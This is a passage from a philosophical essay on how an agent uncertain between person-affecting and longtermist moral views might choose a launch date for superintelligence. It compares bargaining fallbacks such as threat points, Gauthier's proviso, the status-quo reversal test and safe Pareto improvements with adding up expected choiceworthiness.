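The same problem affects the launch date. Suppose the agent must also decide how quickly to release new medicines and other technologies after the launch. Fast release would give living people 100 more expected life-years, and cautious release would raise humanity's chance of a long future by one percentage point. For simplicity, we add these amounts to the figures for each launch date, keep the credences equal, and use the worst-of-each point on the frontier as the fallback.

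If the agent bargains over the two issues separately, the launch comes in 10.6 years and a coin toss decides the speed of release. Living people can expect 1,063 life-years, and humanity has a 93.0% chance of a long future. If she bargains over both together, longtermists accept fast release in return for a later launch, in 11.7 years. Living people can then expect 1,094 life-years, and the chance of a long future is 93.1%, so the outcome is better on both views.

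A different second issue would move the date the other way. If fast release added only 20 life-years and cautious release added three percentage points, the side representing living people would concede cautious release, and the launch would come in 9.7 years. The agent can therefore change the date by choosing which other issues to include in the bargain, without altering her credences or the method for choosing a fallback.

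Instead of choosing a launch date once, she might decide each year whether to launch that year. The views disagree from year 1 until year 29, and each decision has only two options, so the fallback and the Nash solution are both a lottery weighted by credence. With equal credences, she has a 50% chance of launching each year she has not yet launched, and a 97% chance of launching within the first five years. Even with 99% credence in longtermism, she has about a one-in-four chance of launching before year 29. If she bargained once over the date with the same credence, using the lottery over favourite dates as the fallback, she would launch no earlier than year 24. The yearly lottery disadvantages longtermists because a launch is permanent, whereas a decision to wait lasts only until the next draw.

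Newberry and Ord recognise the general problem that a moral parliament taking narrow decisions one at a time can choose a series of actions that is worse than another according to every theory. Putting all of life's choices into one decision would avoid this, but nobody could work out the answer. They recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. This approach would probably favour choosing a date rather than voting annually, but it doesn't settle whether the rules for releasing medicines belong in the same bargain.

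Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more definite answer, decisionism, on which the agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, but almost anyone could settle both questions in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example together, so the agent should bargain over them together. Kaczmarek and colleagues admit that the details depend on what it means to be able to decide on something.

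Those details matter a great deal for a launch date. An adviser can recommend today that a launch happen in eleven years, but she may not be able to guarantee it, because a later government could launch sooner or keep waiting. If her options include only what she can settle herself, she may be left with the question of whether to launch now, which comes up every year with its own lottery. A law or treaty that bound later governments would let her bargain over the date instead.

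## Whether any fallback can be justified

A treaty that bound later governments would let people bargain over the launch date, but they would still need a fallback to bargain from. Predicting what developers will do isn't enough to justify one, because an accurate prediction can still be an unfair starting point. Philosophers who treat morality or justice as a kind of agreement have long faced the same problem, and their disputes suggest some tests that a fallback might have to pass.

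### Threat advantage

In a 1954 lecture, the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite used bargaining theory to settle a dispute between two imaginary musicians. Luke plays the piano, Matthew the trumpet, and each can hear the other. Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, while Matthew prefers the reverse. Braithwaite took both playing at once as the disagreement point and gave Matthew more of the evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) explains that Matthew has a threat advantage because a failure to agree is Luke's worst outcome but not Matthew's.

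The advantage can be large. Braithwaite did not use the Nash solution, but with the payoffs in the encyclopedia, it would let Luke play on only about 7% of evenings, compared with about 31% if the fallback were silence.

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that dividing things according to threat advantage is not a conception of justice. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls extends the objection to political power and wealth. On this view, fair terms must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

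A race can put the side representing living people in Matthew's position. In the mild race of the worked example, living people have almost nothing to lose from a failure to agree, so the agreed launch comes in 0.9 years. This happens without anyone making a threat. The current trajectory has a similar fault under Rawls's wider principle, since it reflects who already owns the chips and employs the researchers. A pause would be no better if longtermist states obtained it through their power to sabotage everyone else's data centres, though it could be justified if people had a right to it. The random-dictator lottery does best on this test. With two views and equal credences, it puts each view halfway between its worst and best outcomes on the Pareto frontier, so neither gains an advantage from having less to lose if bargaining fails.

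Defenders of realistic fallbacks reply that a strong party won't sign an agreement that gives it less than it could get alone. This seems right for treaties. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that if the parties' relative strength without an agreement determines the fallback, the agreement can do very little for the weak. The reply also doesn't help an agent who is uncertain between two moral views, because the views aren't parties that can refuse to sign.

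### Gaining by making others worse off

The economist James Buchanan accepted the realistic starting point for bargaining, which is the outcome people would reach without cooperating, including any coercion. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects both this and John Harsanyi's use of the threat point. In Gauthier's story, masters offer to stop using force if their slaves will keep serving them voluntarily. Both groups gain compared with slavery, but once the force stops, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving.

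A treaty on pace could fail in the same way. Suppose longtermist states accept a launch in 4.1 years because they fear a wasteful race, and the treaty then dismantles the companies' ability to race. If a breakdown would now lead to a fifty-year pause instead of a race, those states would do better to refuse any launch before year 17, so they would want to reopen the treaty.

Gauthier's alternative is a condition he calls the proviso, which he derives from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke. It forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's. Gauthier judges whether one person has worsened another's position by asking how the other would have fared in the first person's absence. By this test, failing to rescue a drowning stranger doesn't worsen his position, but pushing him into the water does.

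A crowded race seems to fail this test. In Gan's model, adding a third racing company raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75% and shortens the takeoff from 28 months to 18. If a catastrophe kills everyone and we use Bostrom's life expectancies, the third company's entry reduces living people's expected life-years from about 620 to about 340, while giving that company a chance of winning. The current trajectory also fails insofar as its companies endanger other people to stay ahead.

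It is harder to say who worsens whose position when one side launches or the other blocks a launch, because that depends on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose developers launch at once with a 20% risk. If nobody would otherwise have built superintelligence, the launch raises living people's expected life-years from 40 to 1,120 and humanity's chance of a long future from zero to 80%, so in expectation it worsens neither side's position. If a careful launch would otherwise have followed in year 29, living people still gain, but humanity's chance is 16 percentage points lower than it would have been with the careful launch.

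Now suppose that longtermists block the launch until year 29. Living people then have 692 expected life-years, compared with 1,120 if the longtermists were absent. By the absence test, the longtermists have worsened living people's position to get what they want, so a pause fails the proviso.

Few supporters of a pause would accept that verdict. They would say that developers have no right to expose anyone to a risk of death without consent, so blocking a launch only protects what people already have. A supporter of an early launch could answer that companies may use their own computers and patients may accept a cure, so blocking takes something away from them. Both are claims about rights, and the expected life-years don't settle them. Someone killed by a failed launch is also certainly worse off than if nobody had launched, whatever their prospects were beforehand.

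The proviso is supposed to supply such rights before any bargaining begins. Lehning notes in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier treats rights as the basis of the agreement, whereas Buchanan derives them from the contract. But the absence test can't assign the right to set a launch date that affects everyone. If either side were absent, the other could choose its favourite date. No feasible outcome gives living people the 1,121 life-years and humanity the 96.2% chance that each would get from its own favourite. Every fallback therefore leaves at least one side worse off than it would be in the other's absence, and the random-dictator lottery leaves both worse off.

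The proviso has a further problem for a single uncertain agent, because it tests whether someone's position has become worse, and people who will never exist have no position. An agent who judges fallbacks this way has already adopted much of the person-affecting view. She could count the longtermist view itself as a party whose position can worsen, but then she would need a reason to think that views, as well as people, can have complaints.

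### Attachment to the present pace

A simpler defence of the current trajectory is that we are already on it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, argue that people often prefer an option just because it preserves the status quo. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and about 58% of those with much less reliable service chose to keep theirs. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had.

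Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. When someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad overall, we ask whether they think lowering it would be bad too. If they do, they should explain why the present value is better than those just above and below it, since this can be true of only a few possible values. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect bias.

They apply the test to human intelligence, but it extends easily to pace. An official might think it would be bad to launch a year earlier than the current trajectory implies, and also bad to launch a year later. Neither moral view in the worked example supports both judgements. If safety work continues at its present slow rate, an immediate launch would be best for living people, while a wait of more than fifty years would be best on the longtermist view. A mixture of the two views could make year 3 the best date,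 but the official would have to defend that particular mixture.

The official might instead appeal to the disruption of changing course. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer in principle, saying that the United States might sensibly keep its customary units even though metric units are better. They add that such disruption happens only once, while the benefits can be permanent. With a launch only three years away, though, changing policy could take up much of the time it was meant to improve. The official could also say that any change is risky, but this favours the present pace only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains.

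Their extended version of the test deals with transition costs by imagining that circumstances change first. Suppose a chip shortage is about to delay the launch by two years, and the official favours subsidies that would cancel the delay. Later the shortage ends but the subsidies' effect remains, so the launch is now due two years earlier than originally planned. If the official would then slow development down again, they are attached to the original date and need to justify that attachment. If they would leave things alone, they have accepted a faster pace than the one they set out to defend.

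Bostrom and Ord say that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, so it is more useful for judging a one-year shift in a launch date than a fifty-year pause. It also challenges the claim that the present pace is good, but someone who uses the current trajectory purely as a forecast doesn't have to make that claim. A pause can equally be called the status quo, because it preserves today's technology, while the current trajectory preserves today's policies. A supporter of a pause should therefore be ready to explain why we shouldn't also withdraw existing AI systems. The test doesn't apply to an unrestrained race or the random-dictator lottery, because neither is defended by appealing to how things are now.

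### What a pair of utilities leaves out

Each of these tests depends on how a fallback would come about, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't use that information. In the worked example, the current trajectory is represented only by 1,068 life-years and an 81.8% chance of a long future. Both solutions would give the same launch dates if sabotage, a natural disaster or an unjust law produced those two numbers.

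The economist John Roemer made a general objection of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a prize that two people can't divide. If either person would win a dollar, both solutions recommend a fair coin toss. They recommend the same if one person would win a dollar and the other ten dollars, because each person's utility scale runs from losing to winning in either case. The difference between the prizes might matter to someone who cares about justice.

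Adding the missing information while keeping the rest of the theory is difficult. Roemer (1990), in *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory*, rewrote Nash's axioms for problems that list the actual alternatives as well as the utilities. The axioms then hardly restrict the result, so Nash's uniqueness result depends on leaving this information out. For any finite list of such problems, one can pick almost any efficient outcome for each, and some rule that satisfies all the axioms will select exactly those outcomes, provided the picks don't directly contradict an axiom.

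Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, agreed with Roemer that principles of justice must take account of which goods are at stake. For Scanlon, a strong preference alone gives a claim little support, and the claim gains force when we can name the interest behind it, such as food, education or religious freedom. This matters for the person-affecting side of the bargain because Bostrom's formula gives forty years that a healthy person would have had anyway the same value as forty more years at the end of a life lasting a millennium. Many people would think that losing the former gives someone a much stronger claim. If so, living people's claim against a risky launch is stronger than their expected life-years suggest, and their claim against delay is weaker, at least for those who would survive the wait.

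Different tests therefore support different fallbacks. The lottery avoids threat advantage and bias toward the status quo, but it doesn't account for who has a right to what or describe what would happen if real talks failed. A pause passes if people have a right not to face the risk, which is disputed. The current trajectory and a race can be good forecasts, but that doesn't make them fair. An agent or a group of governments might look for a method that avoids choosing among these fallbacks.

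### Bargaining over the fallback

The parties could first bargain over which fallback to use. The best argument for this is that people who disagree about a result often agree on a procedure, as when two companies in a dispute accept the same arbitrator. They are most likely to agree when nobody can tell whom the procedure will favour.

In the worked example, each side can tell which fallback suits it, so each will argue for that one. The preliminary talks also need their own fallback in case they fail, and the parties could disagree about that too.

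Adding a stage of bargaining over the fallback doesn't change the launch date. If the parties may propose any fallback and can foresee where each one leads, they can reach every date on the Pareto frontier by choosing that date as the fallback, since bargaining leaves an efficient date unchanged. They are therefore choosing among the same dates as before. If failing to agree on a fallback would leave them on the current trajectory, the Nash solution for the preliminary talks is a fallback that leads to a launch in 4.1 years, which is what they would have agreed without the extra stage. However many stages are added, the last fallback in the chain determines the date, and it must be justified some other way.

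### Averaging over fallbacks

An agent who can't decide between fallbacks could give each one a credence and use the average weighted by those credences. This treats doubt about the fallback like any other doubt, and no single choice of fallback decides the outcome. It doesn't require a common unit, because the agent averages each view's utilities on that view's own scale.

If she divides her credence between the current trajectory and the fifty-year pause, the Nash date gets later as her credence in the pause rises. It is 6.2 years at 10%, 8.8 at 25%, about 13 at 50% and about 18 at 75%. With real parties, the probabilities were forecasts of what would follow a breakdown. Her credences must mean something else, most naturally that she is unsure which fallback is right. She then needs some idea of what makes a fallback right, and the tests above give conflicting answers.

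The main problem with averaging is that it can recommend a date that every candidate fallback rules out, as it does with the launch in year 13. One of her views would then give grounds for complaint, whichever fallback was right. Averaging also gives objectionable fallbacks influence in proportion to her credence in them. If she gives 10% credence to a threat point, she rewards threats a little, even though she may be certain that nobody should reward them at all.

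### Terms that are better whichever fallback holds

No launch date is acceptable under both the current trajectory and the fifty-year pause, but the parties could agree on other things. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea of a safe Pareto improvement for people who act through representatives. These people can sometimes change their representatives' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as before, however the representatives would have handled the original dispute. Nobody has to predict its outcome.

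In bargaining over pace, the governments could agree now on how to make each kind of failure less wasteful. The table applies this idea to three fallbacks from the worked example.

| If talks fail and lead to | Change agreed in advance | Gain for living people | Gain in the chance of a long future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful race | Developers stop taking the shortcuts that add risk | 140 life-years | 10 points |
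| Current trajectory | Developers do the full safety work before year 3 | 44 life-years | 3.4 points |
| Fifty-year pause | The pause ends in year 29 | 263 life-years | 1.2 points |

A strong argument for the whole package is that both sides gain in every row, so they can accept it without agreeing on which row is the right forecast or the fairest starting point. An agent unsure which of two views is right can use the same reasoning to recommend more safety work for any given launch date, since both views favour it.

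The package is safe only if it does not change the rest of the bargaining. If negotiators treated the improved current trajectory as their new fallback, the agreed launch would move from 4.1 years to 3, and longtermists would be worse off for agreeing to better precautions. To prevent this, the governments would have to tell their negotiators to bargain as if failure still meant a launch at 18% risk. This instruction may be hard to enforce, because negotiators who know that failure has become less harmful have a reason to hold out for more.

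The other limitation is that the package doesn't settle the launch date. The improved fallbacks still end in launches at year 0, year 3 and year 29, and the sides disagree about those dates as much as before.

### Adding up instead of bargaining

An uncertain agent could also give up bargaining and go back to adding up the views' valuations, weighting each by her credence in that view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, and it is the most popular method they discuss. It handles moral uncertainty the way expected utility theory handles uncertainty about facts.

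The method doesn't need a fallback. If she measured each view's utilities from a disagreement point, the total would be

p₁(u₁ − d₁) + p₂(u₂ − d₂) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ − (p₁d₁ + p₂d₂)

The last bracket is the same for every option, so it can't affect which one is best. But she now needs an exchange rate between living people's life-years and humanity's chance of a long future. With equal credences, the best launch dates in the worked example are as follows.

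| Life-years per living person that equal one percentage point | Best launch date (years from now) | Fallback that gives the same Nash date |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 4.1 | Current trajectory |
| 28.7 | 10.6 | Even lottery |
| 300 | 25 | Fifty-year pause |

An agent who can't choose between the current trajectory and a pause as the fallback would have the same trouble choosing between rates of 7.3 and 300 life-years per percentage point. The two choices are closely linked because, with equal weights, a Nash agreement values one percentage point at living people's gain in life-years divided by the longtermists' gain in percentage points, and both gains depend on the fallback.

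There is still a good case for choosing the rate. An agent can argue about it directly, by asking how much longer life would have to be to make up for a greater risk of extinction, whereas it is hard to say what would make a fallback correct for one person's moral views. A fixed rate also makes her decisions consistent. In the earlier example, adding the speed of medical releases to a bargain moved the launch date. With a fixed rate, the date is the same whether she decides the two issues together or separately, as long as their combined value is the sum of their separate values.

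The main drawback is that there may be no correct rate. She could set one by rule, for example by scoring outcomes under each view from 0 for the worst on the Pareto frontier to 1 for the best. In the worked example, this gives 28.8 life-years per percentage point and a launch in 10.6 years. If she includes a permanent halt among the outcomes, the rate falls to about 11 and the launch comes in 5.6 years. This rule, like the worst-of-each point, is therefore sensitive to whether a permanent halt is included.

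If she compares the views by counting lives instead, longtermism can dominate her decision. Suppose ten billion people could live around each of 10¹³ stars for just one century. A one-in-a-million credence in longtermism would then be enough to put the best launch date at year 29. Unlike an agent who bargains, she has to limit the stakes herself or accept this result.

She could avoid both the fallback and the scale by acting on the view she has most credence in, a rule Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call "my favourite theory". But the rule ignores how much is at stake, and it depends on how she counts theories. With 60% credence in longtermism and 40% in the person-affecting view, she would wait 29 years. If she then noticed that her longtermism was two slightly different theories with 30% each, she would launch in eight months.

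Fallbacks still matter to real parties when a compromise is chosen by adding up utilities. Treutlein argues against putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale and maximising the sum, because the result can leave a party worse off than no compromise. For example, the launch in 10.6 years gives living people 1,013 expected life-years. If their representatives expect 1,068 from the current trajectory, they have no reason to agree to it.
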